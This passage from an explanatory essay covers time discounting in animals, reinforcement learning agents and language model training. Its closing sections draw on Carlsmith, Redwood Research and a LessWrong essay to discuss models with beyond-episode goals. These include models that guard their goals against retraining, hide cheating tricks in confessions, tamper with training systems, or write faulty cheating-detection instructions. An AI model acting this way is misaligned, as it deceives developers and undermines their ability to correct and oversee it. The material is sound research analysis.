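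The hyperbolic agent's estimates of each path's value had an average squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.57 for agents with a single gamma. A single gamma undervalues long paths in particular. By the formulas, a path of 100 steps with a reward of 10 is worth about 1.7 under this risk, but an agent with a gamma of 0.975 would value it at 0.8.

The advantage shrank or disappeared when the agent's assumptions were wrong. When k was half the true value, the error rose to 0.81, higher than that of the best single gamma. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution, the error was 0.24 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.27 for a gamma of 0.975. That gamma also led the agent to the best path in the original test, so in Pathworld hyperbolic discounting mainly improved the estimates rather than the choice of path.

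The researchers also tried the method on Atari video games, a standard test for reinforcement learning. The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong existing agent, in 14 of 19 games. But an agent that learned values for many gammas and acted on only one of them did nearly as well, so the improvement apparently came from the extra task of learning those values.

These experiments show that hyperbolic discounting can prepare an agent for an uncertain hazard it has not yet experienced. They do not show that interruptions make a learner discount hyperbolically, because the researchers wrote the discounting into the algorithm, and in Pathworld the agent met danger only after training.

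The design also had a flaw, which Schultheis and colleagues pointed out in 2022. The agent uses the same discount function at every step, as if each step were the start of the episode. In the example with 10 and 15 points, it would plan to wait for the 15 but then take the 10 when it became available, like the agent in the last row of the first table. This problem could not show up in Pathworld, because the agent makes only one decision there.

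*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) corrected the flaw for agents that learn values for several gammas. After t steps, the agent multiplies the weight of each gamma by gamma to the power t and rescales the results, so estimates with high gammas get more weight as an episode goes on. If each gamma stands for a possible chance of surviving a step, this is the same calculation as learning from survival, where high hazard rates become less likely the longer an episode lasts.

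Both agents used hyperbolic discounting, and the corrected agent did better than the uncorrected one in 39 of the 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18 percent. The researchers trained each agent for 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million and ran each game three times. The uncorrected agent still did worse when it was given information about the time, so the benefit came from keeping to a consistent plan. The method applies to agents that learn the value of each action. Moghimi and colleagues leave for future work its extension to policy-gradient training, the kind discussed above for language models.

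They also show that the effect of hyperbolic discounting depends on an agent's attitude to risk. In a small grid world, they compared a gamma of 0.8 with a hyperbolic function that falls faster at first and more slowly later. Under the hyperbolic function, an agent that maximised average reward chose a nearer target, while risk-averse agents chose a more distant one. An observer who ignored attitudes to risk could therefore conclude that the same discount function made one agent impatient and another patient.

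### A belief about risk or a preference for sooner rewards

Suppose a model is trained with a 10 percent chance of interruption at every step, and learns to take 10 points now over 15 points ten steps later. Its developers then remove the risk and tell the model so. If it took the 10 because it wanted as many points as possible and expected an interruption, it should now wait. If its goals give less weight to later points, it should still take the 10. It will also take the 10 if it has merely learned a habit of choosing the first reward available.

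All of these models would have earned the same reward in training, so the reward can't have selected between them. In Halevy's terms, the model's choices reflect the sum of its pure time preference and the hazard rate, and we can't tell how much each contributes if the risk never varies. Sozou's account assumes that the agent weighs only probabilities, and *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* notes that this excludes any dislike of waiting itself.

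Varying the risk could separate models that respond to risk from models that always take the early reward. Suppose half of the episodes have no risk, half have a 10 percent risk per step, and the prompt always states which applies. A model that always takes the early reward earns 10 points on average, and one that always waits earns 10.1. A model that waits only when told there is no risk earns 12.5. Training should then favour models that respond to information about risk, and these would probably also wait when told that the risk is gone. If the risk is constant and no prompt mentions it, training does not reward learning to respond to such information.

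A model that discounts only because of risk might still take the 10 because it doesn't believe what it is told. Luhmann and Bixter raise a similar problem with experiments on people, where researchers can't guarantee that a participant will live to collect a delayed payment. A better test would offer the model a reward that comes late but counts even if the episode ends first. A person or model that discounts only because of interruptions should value 15 such points at 15. A model whose goals discount the future would still prefer the 10 now. Researchers should first check that the model understands the rule by asking it how many points each choice earns.

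The difference matters most when a model leaves training. If a model expects a 10 percent risk of interruption at every step, it gives an outcome 100 steps away a weight of about 0.00003, so it will seem to care about almost nothing beyond the next few dozen steps. If this discounting comes entirely from its belief about risk, the weight rises to 1 as soon as the model learns that it will keep running, even though its goals haven't changed.

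## Can impatience arise without any discounting?

Interruptions give an animal a reason to discount, but they seem too rare to explain how impatient animals are. The tamarins that chose between food pellets were indifferent between two immediately and six after 7.9 seconds, a discount rate of about 14 percent per second. If they discounted only because they might die, half of all tamarins would have to die every five seconds. Tannira and Bettencourt put the discount rates measured in people and animals at ten to a hundred times what mortality predicts, and the gap is far wider for choices over seconds. It is large even over a year. In *Time is money*, Mell, Baumard and André (2019) cite figures from 53 countries where people discounted by 46 percent over one year, while average mortality was 0.148 percent.

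An animal can also lose food without dying, because rivals steal it or prey escapes. Stevens and Stephens (2010), in *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity*, think that to explain impatience, such losses would have to be much more common than they probably are in nature, though they add that biologists have hardly any measurements. Henly, Ostdiek and colleagues (2008), in *The discounting-by-interruptions hypothesis*, tested the idea by giving captive blue jays choices between small early rewards and larger late ones, while varying how often interruptions occurred and how long they lasted. The results did not support the hypothesis. An earlier experiment had also failed to find that interruptions made people choose the early reward more often.

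These experiments show that individuals don't adjust their choices to interruptions in the laboratory. Selection could still have given jays a fixed impatience suited to past dangers, but only if those dangers were extreme.

### Food per second

Many biologists assume instead that an animal gets as much food as it can per unit of time. Bateson and Kacelnik (1996) describe this long-term rate as the measure of success in most models of foraging. An animal that maximises this rate can be impatient without discounting.

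Suppose an animal repeatedly chooses between 2 units of food after 2 seconds and 5 units after 10, with a 5-second pause after each meal. Always taking the small meal brings 2 units every 7 seconds, or 0.29 per second. Always waiting for the large one is better, because it brings 5 units every 15 seconds, or 0.33 per second. If the pause lasts only 1 second, the small meal brings 0.67 units per second and the large one 0.45. The animal should now take the small meal, because the large one adds only 3 units, while the eight extra seconds of waiting could bring 5.3 units from more small meals. An observer who didn't know about the pause and assumed exponential discounting would infer a discount rate of at least 11 percent per second, although the animal is only maximizing its food per second.

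The observer might also find that the animal appears to discount hyperbolically. If the pause lasts θ seconds, a meal of size A after a delay of d seconds brings A/(θ + d) units per second. This is the rate for the same meal without a delay multiplied by 1/(1 + d/θ), the hyperbolic discount function with k = 1/θ. Adding the same delay to both meals can also reverse the animal's preference. If the pause is 1 second and both meals come 10 seconds later, the large one brings 0.24 units per second and the small one 0.15, so the animal now prefers to wait for the large one. If the extra 10 seconds are part of every round, it will still prefer to wait after they have passed.

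The same reasoning applies to when a woodpecker should leave a tree. Insects become harder to find the longer it searches, and flying to the next tree takes time. It should leave when the rate at which it finds food has dropped to its average rate over the whole trip, including flights. Biologists call this rule the marginal value theorem. If the food it finds in a tree rises with the square root of the time it spends there, the woodpecker should stay exactly as long as the flight takes, so four minutes if the next tree is four minutes away. Stevens and Stephens report strong evidence from many species that animals stay longer when travel takes longer.

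In *Self-control*, Suter, Radford and Houston (2026) calculate a critical delay beyond which an animal loses energy by waiting for the larger reward. Their model includes the energy an animal burns while eating and while waiting. Large animals burn more energy. If eating takes more effort than waiting, this makes a small meal less worthwhile and the critical delay longer. They suggest that this could explain why larger primates wait longer, even if they have no more self-control than smaller ones.

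The predictions depend heavily, however, on how much faster an animal is assumed to burn energy while eating than while waiting. The model predicts that a bonobo will wait 49 seconds if the rate is three times as high, but the same formula gives only about 17 seconds if it is twice as high. Bonobos in fact waited 74 seconds. For small primates the energy terms hardly matter, so the model cannot explain why marmosets wait longer than tamarins.

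### A good rule in the wrong place

Maximising food per second doesn't fully explain laboratory results either. Stevens and Stephens report that animals often take the small reward even when waiting would bring more food per second, and that the pause between choices has almost no effect on what they choose. The animals seem to compare only the amounts and the delays before food arrives. In the example, an animal doing this would compare 2 units in 2 seconds with 5 units in 10 seconds and take the small meal, however long the pause is.

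According to the ecological rationality hypothesis, selection favoured this short-sighted rule because it works in the wild, where animals rarely choose between two delayed meals and more often decide whether to stay where they are or move on. Suppose the animal travels to a patch, finds 2 units after 2 seconds and can then leave or stay 8 seconds longer for 3 more. The totals are the same as before. The short-sighted rule gives the right answer if the animal compares the 3 extra units in 8 seconds with the 2 units it gets from travelling and starting again.

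| Pause or travel time | Better long-term choice | Rule in the laboratory choice | Rule in the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Wait for 5 units | 1.00 against 0.50: take 2 | 0.29 against 0.38: stay |
| 1 second | Take 2 units | 1.00 against 0.50: take 2 | 0.67 against 0.38: leave |

An animal that looks no further than its next meal still takes travel time into account when deciding whether to leave a patch, because the travel comes before the next food. It ignores the pause in the laboratory choice because that pause comes after the meal.

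Stephens and Anderson tested this in 2001 by giving blue jays a laboratory choice and a patch task with matching amounts and times. In the patch task, leaving gave two pellets and staying gave four. The jays mostly chose the better long-term option in the patch task, but in the laboratory choice they responded only weakly to the long-term rate and took the small reward too often. A later experiment varied the split between travel time and first delay while keeping their total constant. The split did not affect the jays' choices in the patch task, as the hypothesis predicts.

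The short-sighted rule may even have an advantage, because animals judge short times more accurately than long ones. They can tell 3 seconds from 5 more easily than 11 from 13, so including an 8-second pause in both delays makes the comparison more complete but also more prone to error.

Evidence from other species is less clear. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* found that people also chose better in a foraging task than in the standard one, but a later study found no difference. In *Pigeons' (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts*, Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie (2024) tested six pigeons. The pigeons stayed at the patch whether staying led to the larger, later reward or the smaller, sooner one, so they looked patient in the first case and impatient in the second. They stayed even when it took more effort. Blue jays, by contrast, had waited for the larger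 reward in both versions.

Gomes-Ng and colleagues also question whether the tasks are equivalent, since a bird in the first patch version chooses between two more food deliveries and two from a new patch, never between two and four. Their own experiment shows that "impulsive" can be the wrong word for choosing the smaller, sooner reward, because with a 40-second pause, two deliveries after 5 seconds bring more food per second than four after 60.

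### Why having little can make waiting expensive

Waiting can hurt an animal because it takes up time or because the animal has to do without the reward in the meantime. Stevens and Stephens point out that a spider can digest one insect while its web catches another, so a slow meal need not reduce its hunting time. But the spider might still be better off eating sooner, if the food would help it grow and build a larger web.

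Mell and colleagues model what an individual loses by going without resources while it waits for them. An individual can spend resources on reproduction or on "capital", which includes its body, shelter and tools. Each unit of capital helps less than the one before. As in Chu and colleagues' model of growing animals, an individual that is still building capital should discount delayed resources at the rate of return on one more unit of capital, even if those resources are certain to arrive.

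Suppose capital doesn't affect survival, and w units of it produce √w units of resources a month. With 25 units of capital, one more adds about 0.1 a month, so the individual should discount at 10 percent a month. With 400 units, one more adds about 0.025, so the rate is 2.5 percent. The individual stops building capital when the return falls to the individual's death rate, and discounts at that rate from then on.

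This may explain why people in poverty tend to discount more steeply in surveys. Someone sleeping on the street has more to gain from a little money today than someone with a house. But the model also predicts that people will be more patient where investment brings little return. Mell and colleagues conclude that deprivation usually means starting with little, rather than living in a place that effort can't improve. They base this partly on the surveys the model is supposed to explain, so those surveys can't independently test the model. Tannira and Bettencourt give another explanation for the same pattern. People with barely enough to live on can hardly save, so they look impatient whatever their preferences are.

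### Two explanations for the same choice

All these cases share an identification problem: the same choices fit more than one explanation. Under Tannira and Bettencourt's waiting rule, a decision depends only on the difference between the reward's growth rate and the discount rate. An agent that discounts at 5 percent a day and expects a reward to grow by 8 percent a day will wait, and so will an agent that discounts at 2 percent and expects 5 percent growth. If the growth rate falls or the discount rate rises by 4 percentage points, both agents stop waiting.

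Uncertain growth has a similar effect. If an investment grows by an average of 7 percent a year with a volatility of 20 percent, a moderately cautious investor may treat the growth as only 3 percent. If she discounts at 4 percent, she will sell now. An observer who assumed she cared only about average growth would infer a discount rate above 7 percent.

People can differ in patience even when their discounting is identical. Tannira and Bettencourt modeled the best age to retire for workers with different levels of education but the same death rates. The more educated workers retired later because their wages kept rising for longer.

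To separate the explanations, a researcher has to change how fast the reward grows, or what the agent gives up by waiting, while keeping the delay fixed. One way is to vary the pause between choices. This has no effect on a discounter that considers each choice separately, but it can reverse the choice of an agent that maximises its long-term rate of reward. Because animals mostly ignore the pause, varying it can also show that an agent follows a rule that fits neither theory.

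### Time budgets in training

The sources on foraging don't discuss language model training, so the links drawn here are inferences. Delay should reduce total reward in training when several tasks share a fixed budget of steps or tokens, because time spent on one task is unavailable for the others. Suppose a model has 1,000 steps and can do each task quickly, for 10 points in 20 steps, or thoroughly, for 15 points in 40 steps. Quick work earns 500 points in total and thorough work earns 375. Training should therefore favour quick work even with no discounting (gamma at 1) and no risk of interruption.

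If the episode instead has exactly 20 tasks and enough steps to complete them all either way, quick work earns 200 points and thorough work earns 300. Saving time on one task then gains nothing, so training should favour thoroughness.

Time spent between tasks works like the pause between meals. If opening each new task takes 40 steps, the model can finish 16 tasks quickly, for 160 points, or 12 thoroughly, for 180. If tasks opened fast enough, working quickly would earn more, so developers who speed up loading could make a model hurry without changing the tasks or their rewards.

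The effect also depends on which rewards the algorithm uses to reinforce each action. If it reinforces every action according to the total reward over all 1,000 steps, slow work on one task counts against the model because it leaves less time for others. If it reinforces the work on each task according to that task's score alone, training ignores the time lost to later tasks and favours thorough work, even though this lowers the total. The usual practice of treating each response as a separate episode has the same result. Long responses may cost the developer money, but this doesn't train the model to hurry unless the cost affects the reward.

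### Penalties for length

Developers can build that loss into the reward by subtracting a little for every token. In the example with 1,000 steps, quick work earns 0.5 points per step, so a model gives up 0.5 points elsewhere for each step it spends on a task. Subtracting 0.5 points per step in separate tasks leads to the same choice, because quick work then earns 0 and thorough work earns −5.

The coding model discussed earlier can write a quick patch in 1,000 tokens, with a 60 percent chance of success, or a careful one in 5,000, with a 90 percent chance. If success is worth 1 point and the penalty per thousand tokens is 0.05, the careful patch scores 0.65 on average and the quick one 0.55. If the penalty is 0.10, the careful patch scores 0.40 and the quick one 0.50, so training favours hurrying. The two patches score equally at a penalty of 0.075.

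Unlike exponential discounting, a length penalty can make the best choice depend on the stakes. If success is worth 2 points and the penalty rate remains 0.10, the careful patch earns 1.30 and the quick one 1.10, so doubling the value of success makes it worth taking more time. An exponential discounter would choose as before, because doubling both rewards doesn't change their ratio. But a model can learn to respond to the stakes only if they vary in training. If every success is worth 1 point, it may learn to write short patches regardless of the stakes.

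Training can also affect length unintentionally. Liu, Chen and colleagues found such a bias in GRPO (*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025). The algorithm divides each response's effect on the weights by the number of tokens in it. Each token in a correct answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets four times as much reinforcement as each token in an equally good answer of 4,000. If both answers are wrong, each token in the longer one gets only a quarter as much discouragement. GRPO thus favours shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. Removing the division made wrong answers considerably shorter.

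The bias could make a model look impatient or patient, depending on how often the model succeeds in training. If the model mostly fails, its answers may grow longer, and an observer might take this for a willingness to work hard. Either tendency could arise without any preference about when rewards arrive.

### Attempts that finish first

In asynchronous training, some computers generate responses while others adjust the weights. Short attempts come back first, but any advantage this gives hurried behaviour is temporary if the developers use all the results. Suppose half of all attempts take one minute and half take five, and each computer starts a new attempt as soon as it finishes one. The first results will all come from quick attempts. After a while, half of the finished attempts will be slow ones, because every attempt that starts eventually finishes.

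Impatience can last if the training system discards late results, for instance because the weights have changed too much since the attempt began. Slow attempts then never count, however well they turn out. If the algorithm reinforces each attempt by its raw score, quick attempts become more common, even if slow ones succeed more often. If it compares each attempt with the average of those that finished in time, the gains and losses of the quick attempts cancel out. Training then teaches the model which quick attempts work best, but gives it no overall push towards speed and no chance to learn whether slow attempts work better.

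### Artificial agents that forage

In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) tested whether learning agents find the right time to leave a patch. They trained 12 agents in a simulated three-dimensional world with two patches. Reward in a patch fell by about 1 percent with each step the agent spent there, and entering one patch restored the other. Each episode lasted 3,600 steps, so staying in a poor patch left less time to collect reward elsewhere. The distance between patches varied between episodes, and each agent had one of four discount factors.

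The agents learned to leave before a patch was empty, after about 122 steps on average. They stayed roughly 10 steps longer for every extra metre between the patches, as the marginal value theorem predicts. But on average they stayed 15.8 steps longer than is optimal under the theorem, which assumes no discounting. When Wispinski and colleagues allowed for each agent's discount factor, the average difference fell to 0.9 steps. This is partly because opposite errors cancelled out, as the agents stayed too long when the patches were close together and left too early when they were furthest apart.

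Discounting made these agents stay longer because leaving meant travelling without reward before reaching a richer patch. With a gamma of 0.99, for example, the first reward after a 58-step journey counts for only 56 percent of its value. An agent that lingers in a patch may therefore look persistent when it is unwilling to wait for a richer one.

*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) compared three algorithms in a flat world where the patches were 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. By the paper's formula, the best stay in a patch is 24 steps at the shortest distance and 40 at the longest. DreamerV2, which learns to predict its surroundings and practises on imagined sequences of events, came close to the best stay at all four distances but tended to stay slightly too long. PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that makes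 no such predictions, stayed far too long at every distance, and longest when the patches were 3 squares apart. R2D2 failed to learn the task.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute DreamerV2's performance to its ability to predict. Their comparison doesn't show that agents need this ability, because the agents in the 2022 experiment stayed for close to the best length of time without a learned model of the world. Those agents trained for about 120 million steps, while the agents in the newer study trained for 1.5 million and used untuned algorithms. Prediction may mainly have helped DreamerV2 learn faster. Too little training can therefore cause an agent to fail to leave on time, and a tester could mistake that failure for a time preference.

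### Telling a learned hurry from goal discounting

A model that hurries may discount the future, or it may have a better use for its time. It may also have kept a habit from training in which time was scarce, much as the jays applied a rule suited to patches in a setting where it didn't work. A tester can separate these explanations by independently varying how much work a reward takes and when it arrives.

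Suppose the tester first offers 10 points today or 12 next week, each for 500 tokens of work. The tester then offers 10 points for 500 tokens or 12 for 5,000, with all points arriving next week. In one version of this second offer, the model can spend unused tokens on other tasks that are equally rewarding. In another, unused tokens are worthless.

| Offer | Goals that discount steeply | No discounting, uses time well | Habit of short work |
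|---|---|---|---|
| Same work, 10 today or 12 next week | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Short work for 10 or long for 12, unused tokens valuable | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Short work for 10 or long for 12, unused tokens worthless | 12 | 12 | 10 |

The middle row, which is the most like a training run with a shared budget, can't distinguish between the three. A model with a broader habit of taking whatever comes first would also choose 10 points today. Raising the later reward to 1,000 points should make most discounters wait, but not a model that ignores the amounts.

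The way the tester presents the choice could matter too. Like a jay, a model might do better when it decides whether to continue after a partial result than when it compares two complete plans. But as with the pigeons, a model that simply tends to continue will look patient whenever continuing brings the larger reward. The tester should therefore include cases where continuing brings the smaller reward sooner and stopping brings the larger one later.

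## What happens to selection after the last reward?

Mortality, interruption and scarce time make an agent impatient by changing how much reward it can still collect, so they have no effect once there is no reward left. Biologists have studied this case closely because it helps explain why animals age.

### How selection fades with age

In 1966, the biologist W. D. Hamilton calculated how strongly natural selection acts on survival at each age. He imagined a mutation that makes its carriers slightly more likely to die at one particular age, and asked how much more slowly they would multiply. The answer depends on how many births they would still have had. Roper, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Inclusive fitness forces of selection in an age-structured population*, give the formula for a population of constant size. The force of selection on survival at age x is

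(b(x+1) + b(x+2) + ...) / T

where b(y) is the number of births a newborn can expect to have at age y, allowing for the chance that it dies first, and T is the average age at which animals have offspring.

Suppose a newborn can expect 0.5 births at age 2, 0.3 at age 3 and 0.2 at age 4. A mutation that kills 1 percent of its carriers between ages 1 and 2 reduces their expected births by 1 percent. If it acts between ages 2 and 3 instead, the reduction is 0.5 percent, and between ages 3 and 4 it is 0.2 percent. If it acts after age 4, there is no reduction.

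Selection can't remove a mutation that does harm only after an animal's last chance to add descendants, so such mutations build up over the generations. Selection can even favour a gene that harms old animals if the same gene helps young ones breed. Either way, an animal's condition after that last chance is a by-product of what happened at earlier ages.

The decline can also reinforce itself. *The Age-Specific Force of Natural Selection and Walls of Death* (2008) points out that once mutations reduce survival at one breeding age, animals have fewer births left to lose at the others, so selection weakens there too. If each mutation acts at a single age, the model has no stable outcome, and mutations accumulate until no adult survives. If something protects survival at some adult ages, survival can collapse suddenly before the last age of reproduction.

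### How care moves the cut-off

Women often live for decades after their last birth, which Hamilton's formula cannot explain because it counts only an individual's own births. *Rethinking the evolutionary theory of aging* (2003) proposes that selection on survival depends on a weighted average of an individual's remaining births and remaining transfers to others, such as food for children and grandchildren.

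If the animal in the example lives past age 4 and saves an average of 0.2 grandchildren at age 5, selection continues for another year. A grandchild carries about a quarter of its grandmother's genes and a child carries half, so 0.2 grandchildren count as 0.1 births. Selection now acts against a mutation that kills one percent of carriers between ages 4 and 5 as strongly as it would against one that reduces carriers' births by 0.1 percent.

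*The importance of elders* (Davison and Gurven, 2022) estimates how far into later life food sharing could extend selection in humans. At age 40, hunter-gatherer women have only 8 percent of their direct contribution through births still to come, but 45 percent of their possible contribution through food. People over 50 make up 11 percent of the population and provide almost a quarter of the contribution through food. Among chimpanzees, only 2 percent remains at 50. The number of dependent grandchildren peaks when people are in their mid-sixties, and beyond about 70 selection has little left to act on.

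The size of the effect depends on who gets the food. If members of a sharing group are as closely related as parents and children and always cooperate, the food a woman provides between ages 50 and 80 is worth three to five extra children. With more realistic kinship and cooperation half the time, it is worth 0.7 to 0.8 extra children. *Grandmother effects over the Finnish demographic transition* reports that a grandmother's help improved survival only for children aged two to five whose maternal grandmother lived nearby.

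Selection can even favor death over survival at the end of life. In the model of Roper and colleagues, a group has a fixed number of places, and young animals can settle only when an adult dies. An animal that can no longer breed or help may then spread more copies of its genes by dying, if the young that take its place are relatives.

Showing that selection favoured a long life after the last birth requires evidence of how it affected descendants, not just evidence that it occurs. Researchers recently found that female chimpanzees in one population, like humans, outlive their fertility by many years. *Avoidance of reproductive conflict and the evolution of menopause in chimpanzees* lists competing explanations for menopause: it may reduce conflict between relatives over breeding, or it may be a by-product of longer lives or of genes that increase fertility early in life.

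Parental care should also affect how steeply people discount. *A Normative Model of Delay Discounting Across the Lifespan* (Lu and Wang, 2025) derives a discount rate equal to mortality minus the growth rates of fertility and parental investment. If mortality is 1 percent a year, fertility is falling by 10 percent a year and parental investment is rising by 6 percent a year, the discount rate is 5 percent. It would be 11 percent without the parental term. In the paper's simulations, later parental investment moved the age of greatest patience from 35 to about 40. Across 22 cultures, people who reported more motivation to care for their children discounted less, with a correlation of −0.44, though a correlation across so few cultures can't show that caring is the cause.

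### The end of an episode

The reward still to come in a training episode is the counterpart of an animal's remaining births. This comparison is an inference, as the biological sources don't discuss AI. If an episode lasts 100 steps and a model can earn one point at each, a model that gives up after step 60 forfeits 40 points, but giving up after step 100 doesn't reduce its reward.

Selection on births at a given age is proportional to the chance of living that long, so it declines gradually with age. In training with gamma at 1 and no interruptions, by contrast, every reward up to the last step has full weight, and any later reward has none.

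Training also has no close counterpart to mutations that act only in old age, because the same network weights produce a model's behaviour before and after the episode ends. Any concern the model has for later outcomes is therefore more like the late effect of a gene that spread because of its early effects.

Training selects for or against a model's concern about what happens after an episode if that concern affects reward within the episode. In Carlsmith's gold-coin example, a model whose goal is to get coins over all time can earn as much reward as one whose goal is to get them only by the end of the episode. But the first model earns less if it gives up two coins to leave itself a note that will be useful next week.

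Training removes the wider goal faster the more often pursuing that goal loses reward. Suppose the two goals compete as behaviours do in the replicator equation, with a learning rate of 1. If every episode offers a chance to give up two points for a later benefit, the wider goal's share falls from 50 percent to 1 percent in three updates. If only one episode in a thousand does, the same fall takes about 2,300 updates. If none does, the goal can persist indefinitely.

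### Where longer-term goals could come from

Carlsmith uses the term "beyond-episode goal" for an aim that concerns outcomes after the incentivized episode. His simplest reason to expect such goals is that goals don't naturally come with time limits. A model trained to solve mathematics problems in five minutes may learn to want each problem solved, and that desire need not end after five minutes. The model will score badly if it spends its time writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem this century, but if it just works on the problem, its score will be the same whether or not it also cares about what happens later.

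But a goal without a date doesn't always lead to concern for the future. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that wants its answer to be honest. Giving an honest answer satisfies that goal, and the model may be indifferent to everything the answer causes. It can therefore stop caring at the end of the episode without having a discount function.

Models may also measure time differently from their developers. A model could learn that it has 100 keystrokes to finish a task, and those keystrokes might take ten seconds in a simulation or several weeks with a slow user. Carlsmith thinks this makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal stays within an episode only if it covers no calendar time after the episode ends.

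Such a goal could form before the model understands that it is in training, or afterwards, perhaps when it reflects on a jumble of impulses and decides what it wants. Before the model understands its situation, developers can offer it more coins later in exchange for fewer now, and train it not to accept. Once it understands, it may refuse the offer so that it keeps its goal.

In those cases the goal arises independently, and the model later finds that behaving well in training helps achieve it. Carlsmith also considers whether gradient descent could create the goal because a model that has it would try harder to score well. He compares this to turning a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting his synapses, since every small change to the weights would have to improve the score. He doesn't rule it out, because people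 have also found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve in small steps.

Longer episodes do not solve the problem. Carlsmith points out that training on month-long episodes, like training on five-minute ones, puts no direct pressure on a model to care about the year five trillion. But he suspects that a model trained on longer episodes is somewhat more likely to acquire a beyond-episode goal, because it will be more used to thinking about distant consequences and better at predicting them.

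Developers may even create such goals on purpose. They can't wait a year after each attempt to see whether a model's decisions raised profits, so they may reward decisions that look likely to. The model might then learn to please its assessors, or it might come to care about next year's profits. If it comes to care about the profits, training has favoured concern for outcomes that no reward depended on. The assessors' forecasts are less precise than actual results, so they have more trouble telling a model that aims for honest profits from one that aims for profits by any means.

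### Why some people care about a trillion years

Carlsmith argues that a selection process can produce minds whose goals extend far beyond anything it selected for, and gives the example of people who try to influence the world a trillion years from now. The example's implications for models depend on why people have these goals.

Milder forms of the concern are common. Law and Syropoulos (2026) report that most Americans of every political affiliation say they care about people living centuries from now, though they rarely talk about it. This is weaker evidence than the trillion-year case, because human evolution has lasted for thousands of centuries and people can express concern in a survey without giving anything up.

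General reasoning is one possible cause. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* describes an argument from the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen. If a life doesn't matter less because it is far away, it is hard to see why it should matter less because it is in the future. People who accept this reasoning should also care more about strangers alive today. *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* reports that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, do care more about these strangers and are also more inclined to choose whatever does the most good overall. But people who are generous by temperament would show much the same pattern without having followed any argument.

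Culture must play some part, because longtermism has spread within a few decades, too fast for genetic change to explain. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) found that people who care more about future generations also care more about how others will remember them. Selection could easily have shaped a desire for a good reputation, which brings benefits within a lifetime, and culture could then have attached that desire to distant causes. Culture's influence seems to have limits, however. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) argue that longtermist values are unlikely to become permanently established while people remain partial to themselves and those close to them.

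The third possibility, which Carlsmith suggests for models, is that people value things without attaching a date. Someone who thinks suffering is bad need not add "before 2100". On this view, concern should decline with distance in time only because the future is uncertain. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* holds that most people value the welfare of future generations for its own sake, but predicts that this altruism weakens for more distant generations. It could weaken because people's values do discount the future, or because people doubt they can affect it.

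These causes can work together. Someone whose goals have no date attached can come to care about the far future through reflection, and others can then adopt that concern without repeating the reasoning. For language models, each cause would matter at a different stage. Undated goals could appear early in training. A cultural concern could come from pretraining text, which includes longtermist writing. If the concern requires reflection, it should appear mainly in models that examine their own goals. Carlsmith is sceptical of relying much on the human case, because many people never reflect on their goals and those who do often still choose short-term ones.

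The example therefore shows that such goals are possible, but it is little evidence of how common they will be. Longtermists are a small minority, and Carlsmith chose them because their goals are so extreme.

### When one episode affects another

Selection continues to act after menopause because grandmothers can help grandchildren who carry copies of their genes. Ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't reward a model for helping its later copies in this way, even though the same network weights run in every episode. In the example where each day's agent can take one point or give ten to the next day's agent, an agent that has just received ten points ends the day with 11 if it takes and 10 if it gives. It receives the ten points whichever it chooses, so they don't reinforce giving.

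Selection between whole models can change this. Carlsmith imagines developers who have 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, then keep the one that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed early games to do better in the final one would have an advantage. This moves the cut-off for a choice in the first game from the end of that game to the end of the hundredth, much as care moves it from the last birth to the last grandchild. He adds that this kind of selection may be much weaker than gradient descent.

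Without it, when episodes affect one another, training tends to penalise models that want reward on later episodes as well as the current one. The 2026 LessWrong essay mentioned earlier, which compares these models with ones that want reward only on the current episode, describes several ways this could happen. Some developers train models to confess, in a separate episode, whether they cheated on a task. A model that cares about later rewards may hide a trick so that developers don't block it, and lose reward for the dishonest confession. When several copies of a model work on the same software and each is scored on its own part, a copy that helps the others has less time for its own work. A model that tampers with the training system to make future episodes easier uses steps it could have spent on the current task, and may be caught.

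Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, makes a similar argument about a model that cooperates across episodes because it expects its copies to make the same choice. Such a model would sometimes give up reward that reinforces its current actions, so training would remove its tendency to cooperate in this way.

A model could also care about less than the whole episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes models that care only about the return on a single action. They typically behave just like models that want reward over the whole episode, so they are just as useful, but they may be less likely to try to take power.

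Several things could keep a model pursuing goals beyond the current episode. The LessWrong essay says that current training mostly keeps episodes separate, so a model has few chances to lose reward by pursuing such goals. Pretraining text also tends to refer to an AI by its model name, as if all copies were one individual, and training a consistent character may strengthen this. A model that starts to pursue reward may then pursue it for every copy. The essay cites a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks. When they asked it for instructions to help detect such cheating, it wrote faulty ones, although nobody would use them in that episode. Because of how the model was trained, this is weak evidence about ordinary models.

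A model can also protect its goal deliberately, by seeking reward on the current episode so that training doesn't change the goal. This is harder for a model that wants reward in later episodes than for one that wants, say, as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip model gains nothing by acting on its goal until it leaves training, but the other model can easily help a copy of itself in the next episode, and each time it does, it risks having its goal changed. Only a small change is needed to make it want reward just for the current copy, because that goal is so similar to wanting reward for all copies. For the same reason, a model that wants reward only on the current episode could drift towards wanting it for all copies after release, perhaps through notes its copies leave for each other.

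For near-future models that pursue reward for its own sake, the essay's estimates are:

| What the model wants | Probability |
|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode only | 55 percent |
| Reward on later episodes too, and it protects this goal from training | 25 percent |
| Reward on later episodes too, and it does not protect this goal | 20 percent |

The estimates are tentative judgements. They assume that near-future models won't be very good at protecting their goals, that their sense of self will be easy to change, and that training will include some contact between episodes. If episodes stayed completely separate, the outcome in the last row would be more likely by the essay's reasoning.

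### A smooth curve or a deadline

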